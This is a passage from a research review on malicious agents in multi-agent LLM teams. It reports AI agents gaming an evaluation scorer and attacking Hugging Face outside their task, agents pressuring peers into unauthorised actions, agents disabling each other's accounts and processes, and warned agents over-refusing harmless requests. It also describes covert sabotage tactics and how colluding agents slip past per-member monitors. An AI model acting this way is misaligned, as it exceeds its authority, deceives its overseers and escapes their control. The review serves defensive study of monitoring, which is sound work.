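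A malicious member can gradually replace the original task with a related one. On a team building a password reset page, the reviewer might remark that customers would need fewer resets if they chose passwords they could remember, and ask whether the page should help them do so. The coders take up the idea, and the team delivers a page with good password advice and a reset button that doesn't work. Every reply fits the one before it, so a monitor would have to compare the discussion with the original request to notice the shift. Even then, a change of direction could be a real improvement.

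**Stating false facts as settled.** One coder says that the shop's web framework already limits how often a visitor can request a reset, so nobody needs to write that limit. The claim is false but looks like useful advice. Once the planner repeats it, the team relies on it, and it no longer looks like one member's claim. A monitor can catch the error by checking the framework's documentation, but it first has to pick this statement out of hundreds of similar ones.

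**Delaying by excess thoroughness.** The malicious member raises the time, tokens or steps the team uses from a normal level *C* to a much higher level *C*′, while keeping the result about as good as before (close to *O*\*). The tester might ask for checks on ever older browsers, then for a second look at tests that have already passed. Each request could be good practice, and nothing looks wrong with the finished page, so the company notices only the higher bill.

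### How much damage the behaviours caused

Xie and colleagues measured the damage in teams whose members all ran on GPT-4o-mini. They tested the teams on 100 questions from each of six datasets under all three communication structures, first with no malicious member and then with one, placed at random, that showed each behaviour in turn. The table shows accuracy for the decentralized team on three of the datasets: HumanEval (short programming problems), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions).

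| Malicious member's behaviour | HumanEval | GSM8K | MMLU | Tokens per MMLU question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None present | 84% | 96% | 85% | 6,503 |
| Argues for a worse option | 74% | 85% | 73% | 7,664 |
| Shifts the question | 51% | 89% | 79% | 7,279 |
| States false facts | 55% | 67% | 76% | 6,971 |
| Delays | 77% | 95% | 83% | 10,941 |

With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the drops of 29 and 33 points in coding are far too large to be chance. Many of the smaller differences could be chance. Delay barely changed accuracy but raised token use on MMLU by 68%.

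HumanEval probably understates the harm a member does by arguing for a worse option in coding. On a multiple-choice question, the worse option is a wrong answer and lowers the score. HumanEval only checks whether a program passes its tests, and a program can pass while being slow, hard to maintain or insecure in a way the tests don't cover. For example, a password-reset page whose links stay valid for seven days would pass any test that only requests a link and clicks on it.

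The next table gives the average loss of accuracy over all six datasets, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

| Behaviour | Decentralized | Centralized | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for a worse option | 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Shifts the question | 11.7 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| States false facts | 18.8 | 9.3 | 12.2 |
| Delays | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

Xie and colleagues consider the layered structure considerably robust because roles are separate and a validator checks the final result. Their coding results support this. False facts cut the layered team's score from 76% to 66%, and shifting the question cut it to 62%, but under attack it still did better than the decentralized team, which had started 8 points higher. They also write that the layered team's accuracy on GSM8K stayed high under every attack, but in their own results it fell from 94% to 73% with false facts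 and to 69% with a shifted question. The centralized team, which scored 93% without an attacker, still reached 84% and 87% under the same attacks.

On average, the centralized team lost the least. This may be partly because its members had less influence on one another, whether helpful or harmful. With no attacker, it scored 76% on MMLU, the same as the decentralized team scored with a member spreading false facts. Xie and colleagues also expect a centralized team to be highly vulnerable when the coordinator is malicious, but they report averages rather than results by the attacker's position.

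The earlier paper *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) also found that a hierarchy helps. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones, where work passes down a chain. The paper credits this advantage to a higher-level member that compares several answers to the same subtask. In the layered team of Xie and colleagues, an analyst, a solver and a validator worked one after another, so the validator usually saw only one solution. In this respect the team was more like a chain than a hierarchy, which could explain why it was weak in mathematics, but not why it held up in coding. For the password job, a reviewer that compares two independent designs would probably be a better safeguard than one that approves the only design it receives.

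### Results with newer models

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from July 2024, and a stronger model might be harder to mislead. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with current models. It used teams of four, with all members running either GPT-6.1-sol or the smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B. The facts needed for each task are split among the members, so none of them can solve it alone. Each member does the part it can handle and passes the rest to a teammate of its choice. An honest GPT-6.1-sol team solved 91% of the tasks.

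One malicious member still did a lot of damage. The work reached that member in about 70% of runs, and the failure rates here cover only those runs, on tasks that the honest team had solved. The GPT-6.1-sol team failed every time when the malicious member rewrote the user's task, and in 46% of runs when it passed on a corrupted intermediate result. Padding the task with extra text multiplied the team's input tokens by 7.7 but lowered accuracy only from 91% to 84%.

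These attacks resemble three of the four covert behaviours but are not the same. A member that shifts the question has to persuade colleagues who can still read the original, whereas rewriting the task replaces the original for every later member. The 100% failure rate therefore shows how much the team relies on each handover, but it is weak evidence about gradual persuasion. False intermediate results are a closer match for false facts, and GPT-6.1-sol recovered from them more often than not. Qwen3.8-27B failed in 86% of these runs, but that figure is hard to interpret because its honest team solved only 38% of the tasks, so many of its earlier successes might have failed on a second attempt even without an attack.

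*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) provides a second comparison. It mainly studies an attack through a team's shared memory, but it also tests two attacks that work within a single discussion. Three members running on GPT-5.4-nano, one of them malicious, debated 100 questions from each benchmark for two rounds.

| Malicious member's behaviour | MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
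|---|---|---|
| None present | 83% | 83% |
| Openly argues for a chosen wrong answer | 80% | 66% |
| Introduces subtle errors | 72% | 71% |

Open persuasion hardly worked on MMLU-Pro, where honest members can often work out the answer themselves. It worked much better on TruthfulQA, where many people believe the false answer. Subtle errors lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 11 points, yet only 3.6% of the questions that the honest team had answered correctly ended on the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Most of the damage apparently came from confusing the team rather than persuading it of a particular answer. A monitor that looks for a member pushing one answer would miss this damage.

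Newer models still have the problem, but neither experiment repeats all four behaviours, so we don't know how well a strong model resists a colleague who slowly changes the subject, or how often it would accept the seven-day link.

### The trade-off between damage and visibility

Xie and colleagues argue that the most harmful behaviour is, roughly, also the easiest to notice. In their decentralized team, the MMLU score dropped 12 points when members argued for a worse option, 9 when they gave false facts, 6 when they shifted the question and 2 when they delayed. The F1 score of their detector fell in the same order, from 0.78 for arguing for a worse option to 0.65 for delay. Members that invented facts without any disguise were even easier to catch.

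A plausible reason for this pattern is that a member has to push for a different answer to change the team's, and this leaves traces in the discussion. The 2024 study of faulty agents found a similar conflict between causing errors and avoiding detection. Members instructed to make mistakes sometimes made none, because they also had to keep their mistakes hidden.

The results of Laws and colleagues support the same conclusion. They gave an auditor language model a complete record of each run, told it that an attack had taken place, and asked it to name the culprit. When the malicious member gave the user a wrong answer, the attack always succeeded and the auditor always named the right member. When the malicious member corrupted intermediate results instead, the attack succeeded in 46% of runs, and the auditor named the right member in 83%. Because the auditor knew there had been an attack,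 these figures measure how well it assigns blame, not how well it would notice sabotage.

But the evidence for the trade-off may not apply to coding teams, because Xie and colleagues tested detection only on conversations about MMLU questions. In coding, shifting the question lowered performance by 33 points and introducing false facts lowered it by 29, compared with 10 for arguing for a worse option. If the two more harmful behaviours are as hard to detect in coding as they were on MMLU, the most damaging members of a coding team will not be the easiest to detect.

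How visible sabotage is also depends on what the monitor measures. Delay was hardest to catch for a detector that judges what members write, but it increased token use by a third in the centralized team and by two thirds in the decentralized one, which a simple token counter could register. The counter would need a separate baseline for each team, since an honest decentralized team used more than six times as many tokens per MMLU question as an honest layered one. It would also have to count the tokens members read, not just those they write. In the padding attack by Laws and colleagues, the team's output tokens fell by a tenth while its input tokens grew nearly eightfold, so the extra work fell on the honest members who had to read the padding.

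### Malice, incompetence and caution

A reader of the coder's argument for seven-day links will wonder whether the coder is malicious, mistaken or just concerned about the customers. Reid and colleagues distinguish unreliable agents, which fail incompetently, from agents that "fail competently" while pursuing their own goals. This distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply to a record of messages, because honest teams make so many mistakes.

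In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 7,300 tasks given to teams with no planted malicious member. Nearly half ended in a wrong answer, and of 500 runs that ended correctly, 91.2% still contained at least one error. Persistent wrong framing, in which a team sticks to a misreading of the task, looks much like the result of a malicious member shifting the question. It occurred in 60% of the failed runs and 8% of the successful ones, so a monitor that raised an alarm each time would flag roughly a third of these honest runs. The teams ran on open models, many of them small, and stronger teams would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

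Delay can also have innocent causes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that agents using Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps they had already taken in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so repetition was not a sign of trouble. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of attacks that waste computing power, notes that overlong reasoning often stays on topic and can look like an extreme case of normal output.

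Written criteria for telling sabotage from honest behavior can miss a covert member. *PropGuard* (2026), a system for finding and repairing compromised members, instructs its diagnosing model to suspect an agent that asserts answers without evidence or tries to manipulate others, but not one that expresses real uncertainty or discusses several viewpoints without pushing a particular wrong answer. This exception reasonably protects honest doubt, but a tester that delays the team by raising one consideration after another would probably pass too, because it pushes no wrong answer. *PropGuard* also has the model check the agent's memory for planted text. That would settle many cases, but a customer who sees only the messages can't do it.

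An auditor's accuracy also depends on what it is asked. When Laws and colleagues asked their auditor to explain a failure, without mentioning malice, it traced corrupted intermediate results to the right member in 49% of cases. When they asked it to find an adversary, that rose to 83%. But the test included no runs that had failed through honest error, so it doesn't show how many innocent members the auditor would accuse when prompted this way.

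Behaviour over a longer period might be more informative. Honest mistakes should vary, while a saboteur's should keep serving the same end. An honest member should also change its mind when a colleague corrects it. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, build on this idea by treating faulty members as only temporarily unreliable, since further discussion may correct them. Yet the honest teams in Pitre and colleagues' study often ignored corrections, and a clever saboteur can concede a point once the damage is done. Concealment would be stronger evidence. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A tester that reports a check it never ran, according to the tool log, meets part of that definition, although models also make false reports by mistake.

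### When the motive matters to a defender

A member's motive often doesn't matter for limiting immediate damage. In the 2024 study, automatically inserting errors into members' messages lowered the accuracy of teams running on GPT-3.5 by 12.1 points, and instructing a member to be faulty lowered it by 11.4. Some defenders therefore ignore intent. *BRA-Audit* (2026), a method for deciding which steps of a team's work to inspect, classifies an agent as malicious if it produces corrupted information for any reason, including a hallucination or a broken tool. Lee and colleagues filter out low-quality answers without asking whether the sender is incompetent or hostile.

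A limit on the resources an agent may consume works the same way. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests such a limit on a tool-using agent. When an attacker inflated the output of the agent's tools, the limit cut token use from about 720,000 to 186,000. The agent completed 87% of normal tasks, compared with 83% without the limit, but it completed fewer tasks than the unlimited agent under the heaviest forms of two other attacks. The paper tested only single agents. In the coding team, a limit would cap what an obstructive tester could waste, but it might also cut short a tester that has found a real problem.

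Knowing a member's motive helps a defender predict what it will do next. If an honest coder makes a serious mistake in 1% of routine jobs, the company can expect roughly the same rate in similar jobs. A malicious coder can do flawless work for months and wait until it is assigned the password page. It can also learn which mistakes the reviewer overlooks, so its past record is a poor guide to the risk. The amount of evidence a company needs should therefore depend on what it plans to do. If a tester seems to have skipped a test, the company can run the test without knowing why, but it needs stronger evidence to distrust everything the tester has approved.

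Clear requirements make it possible to identify some security failures without judging motive. Yang and colleagues count a loss of accuracy or a change in behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a stated property. If the company requires reset links to expire within an hour, the seven-day link breaks that rule regardless of who proposed it or why, and an automatic test can catch it. Without such a rule, somebody on the team has to object for the link to be caught.

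## Why teammates do not catch a malicious member

Four other members of the coding team could object to the seven-day reset link. The planner knows what the company asked for, the second coder may know how long such links usually last, and the tester and reviewer are there to find faults. At least one of them seems likely to notice the problem, provided they make different mistakes, but this helps only if the team listens when just one member objects.

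### How much four checkers add

Suppose each of the four peers notices a given fault with probability 0.3. If their misses are independent, all four miss it with probability 0.7<sup>4</sup> = 0.24, so at least one notices it 76% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, the chance that at least one notices it is 30%, the same as for a single peer.

Most teams probably fall in between. Suppose all members miss the same half of faults, and each member independently notices any other fault with probability 0.6. One member alone still notices 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of faults, but the chance that at least one of *n* members notices a given fault is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4<sup>*n*</sup>).

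| Number of peers | Err independently | Share a blind spot for half of faults | Always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 30% |

When checkers share a blind spot, a company that goes from four to ten gains one percentage point. Adding checkers helps only to the extent that the new ones can detect what the others miss.

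Even when someone notices the fault, the team may not act on it. If the five members decide by majority vote, three of the four honest ones must reject the link, because the malicious one won't. With independent errors, at least three notice the fault with probability 4 × 0.3<sup>3</sup> × 0.7 + 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or about 8%. If they always erred together, the probability would rise to 30%. Independent checkers are therefore useful only if a single objection can stop the work or change the others' minds. But if any member can stop the work and each peer wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes, four independent peers will hold up about 19% of them.

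### Members act on what they receive

Members of a team build on each other's messages, which makes the team work but also makes them bad at catching a malicious member. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), researchers added a comment to faulty code stating that someone had corrected the bug. In the published example, another agent found the bug when the comment was absent but approved the code when it was present. Comments like this could mislead all six systems they studied.

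Anthropic tested whether newer models notice a lying teammate. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report eventually contradicted an honest one. Newer models generally did better. As the rate of lying increased, the Sonnet models' accuracy on the route task fell to 62%, while Mythos 5, a larger model, stayed near 85%.

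This test was easier than most teamwork because the reports overlapped. A company divides a job among agents so that they don't all do the same reading. If only one coder has opened the web framework's documentation, nothing in the team's messages will contradict its false claim that the framework limits reset requests. The others would have to check the documentation, which would take up some of the time that dividing the work was meant to save.

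Agents may also see less of each other's work as they get better at avoiding conflicts. Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that were merged fell steeply as the team grew from 10 agents to 80. Agents running two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, got most of their changes merged, but largely by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared code and still got their changes merged. Anthropic did not test for sabotage here, but when only one agent works on a file, few teammates are in a position to notice harmful code in it.

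### One objector against a consensus

Suppose only the tester discovers that an old reset link still works after the customer has changed the password. The rest of the team has seen only good results. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice and the facts that would correct it are scattered among individuals.

Anthropic gave such problems to groups of four agents, which discussed a decision about hiring, investment or buying property and then voted for one of two options. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running on the other models did so in only 17 to 36%, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

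None of these groups had a malicious member. A saboteur in such a group could do harm just by agreeing with the apparent consensus, without inventing anything. The votes don't show where the discussion failed. Anthropic points out that in human groups, people either never mention what only they know or stop pressing it once the others agree with each other. If agents keep facts to themselves, the company could require each member to list what it knows before the discussion starts. This would achieve little if agents already share their facts and their colleagues ignore them.

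### Members that run on the same model

Anthropic describes agents as "low variance", meaning that copies of one model often act alike where people would differ. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their code branch. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

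Agents that reason similarly can coordinate even without communicating. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods at the same cost to each, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public list, so a monitor searching their messages would have found no agreement.

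These experiments show that copies of a model make the same choices. They don't measure whether copies also overlook the same faults, although this seems likely. If one copy accepts a reset link that lasts seven days, a reviewer running on the same model will probably accept it too. A shared tendency like this could also explain why, in Ahn and Chang's debates, arguing openly for a wrong answer worked much better on common misconceptions than on reasoning questions.

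METR ran into a related problem when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. It had far too many transcripts for its investigators to read, so it had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. These agents often uncritically adopted the perspective of whichever agent they were reading about, and the investigators worried that this made the summaries too charitable. Sharing a model can't fully explain this, since about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a different OpenAI model. A reviewer that spends hours reading another agent's reasoning may start to accept its premises, whatever model the reviewer runs on.

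Anderson recommends running monitors on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. He says this is unusual today. The same reasoning applies to the coding team's reviewer. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test groups did, because they will have different histories and makers. Neither estimates how much closer to 76% a mixed team would get.

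### Asking members to object

In the 2024 study of faulty agents, researchers also tried to make teammates better at guarding against faulty members. They tested six published multi-agent systems, two for each of three structures, on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. They made one member faulty at a time and did not tell the others. Hierarchical teams lost the least performance and linear teams the most. This order is probably more reliable than the exact figures, because the paper's abstract gives the loss for hierarchical teams as 5.5 points, while its conclusion gives 12.1 and 9.2, depending on how the errors arose. Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6 points, and least in translation, by 4.7.

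Honest members did catch blatant errors. When the researchers raised the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three of the systems did better because other members noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Occasionally, a member who corrected a planted error also removed an unplanted one nearby. Hidden errors were harder to catch, and they did more damage when the team used a more capable model. Teams with a member instructed to make stealthy errors lost 11.4 points on GPT-3.5 and 18.2 on GPT-4o, which was better at following that instruction.

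Longer discussion did not solve the problem either. In one two-member system with planted errors, discussions averaged 8.9 rounds for programs that passed and 11.6 for programs that failed. The members evidently spent more time on the problems they failed to solve.

The researchers proposed two remedies. The Challenger is text added to every member's role description that allows the member to dispute what it receives. They reasoned that a tester running on the same model as the coder usually has the knowledge to spot a coding error but is instructed only to test. The Inspector is an extra member that intercepts every message and corrects any errors before passing it on. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved by one of the linear systems, in which an analyst, a coder and a tester work one after another.

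| | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty member | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder instructed to make hidden errors | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into the coder's messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, the remedies recover "up to 96.4% errors", but this figure is the share of lost performance recovered, not the share of errors. The faulty coder lowered the team's score from 76.2 to 43.3, a loss of 32.9 points. Both remedies together raised it to 75.0, recovering 31.7 points, or 96.4% of the loss. This is the best case, and the same calculation for inserted errors gives 93%.

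Even so, these are large gains from a few lines of instructions and one extra agent, and they suggest that much of the damage occurred because nobody had asked the other members to check. But the test conditions favoured the remedies. Each task was a short, self-contained programming problem, so a checker could see everything it needed to judge the code. A checker that reads only the coder's sentence about customers and expiring links does not have that information. The researchers also assumed an honest Inspector, but a malicious one could rewrite every message in the team. And the Challenger gives a saboteur the same right to dispute as everyone else, which would help a member who wants to delay the team.

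### The cost of wary members

A company could go further and tell its agents to distrust suspicious messages. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured the downsides of doing this in a simulated chemical laboratory run by seven agents. The researchers sent one agent an instruction designed to cause an explosion. Infected agents passed it on in their own words, so it spread somewhat like a computer worm. One defence was a written warning in each agent's instructions. The other, which the paper calls a vaccine, was a false memory of receiving a malicious message and handling it safely. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses malicious instructions, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop them from spreading.

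In a separate test, they gave the agents requests that were odd but harmless and counted how many they accepted.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Each figure for explosions is an average over five models and 180 runs, with a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the active vaccine's lead over the warnings could be chance. But the warnings also made agents refuse far more harmless requests than the vaccines did, and that difference is too large to be chance. On one version of GPT-4o, the warnings prevented every explosion but cut acceptance of harmless requests from 92% to 26% with the passive version and 17% with the active one. A tester that wary would refuse many legitimate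 requests from its colleagues. The vaccines barely reduced acceptance, perhaps because an agent that has seen an example of a malicious message doesn't have to guess what one looks like, as it does with a general warning.

These results are from 2024 models, some of which reacted oddly. GPT-3.5, for example, became easier to attack after a written warning. More importantly, agents vaccinated against obviously dangerous messages, such as calls to mix explosive chemicals, might still accept a polite argument for longer-lived links. Peigné and colleagues also measured cooperation by whether an agent agreed to one request, which is only a rough guide to how well a team gets its work done.

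Anthropic's two trust experiments show why no single level of suspicion is right. Making all agents more sceptical would help an agent facing a lying scout, but it would hurt a group with a hidden profile, which should trust its lone dissenter more. People solve this by making their trust depend on things like a colleague's record.

Suspicion can also turn honest members against one another. Anthropic had three copies of a model each translate the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing each other's processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Agents on Mythos 5 eventually agreed on a truce in 98% of 120 runs, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict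 ended by force or never ended. A monitor would have seen real sabotage in these runs, although nobody had planted a malicious member.

### Peer influence in the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the largest known case of agents influencing one another outside a designed experiment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how it began. The company was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store, and began leaving notes there. Of the tasks they discussed on their improvised message board, 93% were among those 198. Together they tried to fool the program that would score them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how that program worked.

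According to METR, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack early on July 11. After one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share rose above 90%. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board. Those that joined recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. In its private reasoning, one agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Anderson takes this quotation from a Black Hat security conference talk by Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI (SC Media, 2026).

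Agents sometimes drop an objection when another agent presses them. One agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its task covered a test target and not a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. The sender had no authority to give it, and anyone could post on the board under any name. In a second case, an agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to put it off. A colleague urged it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others, and it appears to have given in.

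The agents did check one another on some matters. When one predicted the next wave of system resets from thin evidence, others quickly showed that it was wrong. When another proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and invited a veto, a colleague rejected the idea as manipulation of a real person. But the whole project rested on the agents' false belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did neither, so they could have submitted the answers they had worked out soon after the board began. Hundreds of agents shared this belief, and their discussions did not correct it.

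Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes several that called the activity unethical and left. Anderson knew of no agent that had tried to report or stop the group, but OpenAI's account, published the same day, describes a few that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. An agent that leaves without alerting anyone avoids wrongdoing itself, but the group continues with one fewer objector and the operator doesn't find out.

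It is hard to say how much of the misbehaviour the group caused. Anderson notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for a way to cheat, which would have made them easy to persuade. A fair comparison would repeat the evaluation with the board closed. The group did make the agents more capable, since METR concludes that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the group's results alone. Anderson also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to contain. He suspects that this may be partly because realistic spread is hard to reproduce in an experiment.

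OpenAI believes that the agents' habit of setting up their own channels came from training in which they worked together through an official tool. It is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. If Peigné and colleagues' results carry over, OpenAI will also need to check how many legitimate requests its agents start to refuse.

The incident is evidence of peer influence, but it does not show that monitors that read agents' writing failed, because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, did not cover these evaluations. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that protect its public products, but its ordinary security monitoring was on. According to OpenAI's technical report, a tool raised an alarm about network scanning on June 27, during an earlier run. Staff traced the scanning to agents that were using the software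 store as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. After a second alarm on July 5, the company took the store offline and rebuilt it, which wiped the board, but by July 8 agents had set up a new one. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

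## Monitors that read actions, conversation histories and model internals

A company that cannot rely on teammates to object to a malicious member can have a separate model monitor the team. The simplest monitor judges each action by itself. More elaborate ones consider a member's earlier actions, read the whole team's conversation, or inspect the members' model internals. *ORBIT* gives the most direct comparison of the simpler designs, because it tests them on the same coding jobs against both a lone saboteur and a colluding pair.

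### Judging each action by itself

A stateless monitor has no memory. In *ORBIT*, the software sends the monitor each message and tool call as soon as a member produces it. The monitor is GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap model, which sees only that item and instructions on what to look for. It returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1 with a short reason. If the score reaches a threshold, normally 0.5, the software either deletes the message from the conversation or refuses to run the tool call and tells the member that it blocked the call.

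This design's main advantage is that it can stop an action before it has any effect. Its weakness is that it sees little. In the coding team, the monitor would see that a coder is about to make a folder public, but not that the other coder has started storing customers' requests there.

Monitoring costs little. An average run with four coding issues cost about 80 cents, including the members' own work. Delay can be a bigger problem. In a task where agents divide up work, waiting for the monitor took so much of the time limit that members got only about 40% of their turns, and the researchers excluded those runs.

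### Remembering one member's history

A guardian agent makes the same decision at the same moment, but keeps a log *H*<sub>*i*</sub> of everything member *i* has written, with turn numbers. When the member writes something new, the guardian reads the log, scores the new item in that context, and adds it to the log whatever the verdict. It might therefore notice when a coder asks which checks the reviewer runs and, twenty messages later, writes code that those checks would miss.

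A monitor with memory has to read much more. If a member writes *n* messages of *m* tokens each, a stateless monitor reads *mn* tokens in total, while a guardian that rereads the log each time reads *mn*(*n* + 1)/2. For 100 messages of 500 tokens, the totals are 50,000 and about 2.5 million tokens. Reusing earlier processing of the log would reduce the computation, but the log must still fit into the guardian's context window.

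### One saboteur and a colluding pair

In *ORBIT*'s main coding test, several GPT-5.4 agents fix different bugs in one shared code base. In some runs, one agent has secret instructions to fix its bug properly and also plant a security flaw that looks like normal development work. In others, two agents each make a change that is harmless alone but creates a flaw when combined with the other. For example, one agent might write a function that opens files without checking which files a user may see, and the other might call it as if the check were there.

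The researchers compared four defences, with 50 runs for each entry in the table.

| Defence | Lone saboteur succeeds | Colluding pair succeeds | Bugs fixed in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
| Warning in the members' instructions | 64% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Stateless monitor | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |
| Separate model that summarises tool results | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |

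Without a defence, the lone saboteur was far more successful than the pair, presumably because the pair had to make two halves of a flaw fit together. With either monitor in place, the pair was more successful, so an attacker who can plant two members in a monitored team would do better to have them collude.

The size of the failure is uncertain. The stateless monitor's 60-point reduction against the lone saboteur has a 95% confidence interval from 46 to 74. Its effect on the pair was 0, with an interval from a 14-point decrease to a 14-point increase, so this experiment can't rule out that the monitor prevents almost half of the pair's attacks. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two effects, however, because the interval for that difference runs from 40 to 80 points. The monitor also stepped in repeatedly against the lone saboteur but found almost nothing to block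 in the collusion runs.

In the bottom row's defence, a model without tools reads each tool result and passes on a summary, so that instructions hidden in a file never reach an agent that can act on them. This lowered the share of bugs fixed by about 9 points. Its 6-point gain against collusion could easily be chance, but in the transcripts the summaries dropped notes that the colluders had left for each other in the project's files, which may explain how the defence could work.

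### Why history did not help

*ORBIT*'s guardian keeps a separate log for each member. When it judges the agent that calls the unsafe function, it has that agent's full history, but the function is in the other agent's log. None of the four defences reads the function and the call together. If each is about as common in honest work as in malicious work, Hu and Wang's limit for single messages also applies to single members' histories, and even a better model could not catch the flaw from one log.

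The halves may not have been so innocent. An experienced reviewer might well question a function that opens files without a check. GPT-5 Nano is a small model, and a stronger monitor with the same narrow view might also have objected. *ORBIT* doesn't include that comparison, so its result could reflect the monitor's lack of information, lack of skill, or both.

The monitors' instructions may also have affected the results. Researchers can tell *ORBIT*'s monitors which kind of attack to expect, and the framework lists warning signs for injected instructions and compromised agents but not for collusion. The signs for compromised agents describe messages that try to manipulate another agent, not flawed code. The monitors probably caught the lone saboteur because many of the flaws it wrote look dangerous on their own, such as a line that runs any text it receives as code. Giving a guardian a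 joint log and telling it to look for changes that are harmful in combination would be a fairer test of whether history helps against collusion.

The 12% figure for the lone saboteur is probably too optimistic, because the attacks came from fixed templates and the attacker did not adapt to the monitor. A real saboteur would learn from each blocked tool call and could try another version.

### False blocks and the threshold

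At the normal threshold, the stateless monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 harmless runs, or 28%. The agents usually tried another approach and finished anyway. The share of bugs they fixed fell by 3.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A false block therefore does little harm when the agent can retry, but it would be more disruptive if each one required a human to step in.

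The table shows how much protection the monitors give up at higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Lone saboteur succeeds: stateless monitor | False blocks | Lone saboteur succeeds: guardian | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 | 12% | 31 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 | 24% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 32% | 4 |

The guardian did no better than the stateless monitor at any threshold, even though the saboteur had instructions to spread its work over several edits, which memory should make easier to detect. Perhaps the dangerous line was visible in a single edit, no matter how many other edits surrounded it.

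### Comparing teams with single agents

These experiments compare kinds of attack on a team, so they don't show whether the same models would be safer working alone. *ORBIT* tests this for harmful requests from a user, such as a request to write an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number. The agents control a web browser, and either one agent does the whole task or several divide it. The table shows how often they completed the harmful task, out of 100, with no defence.

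| Model | Alone | Centralized team | Team of peers | Centralized team with shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17% | 36% | 22% | 34% |

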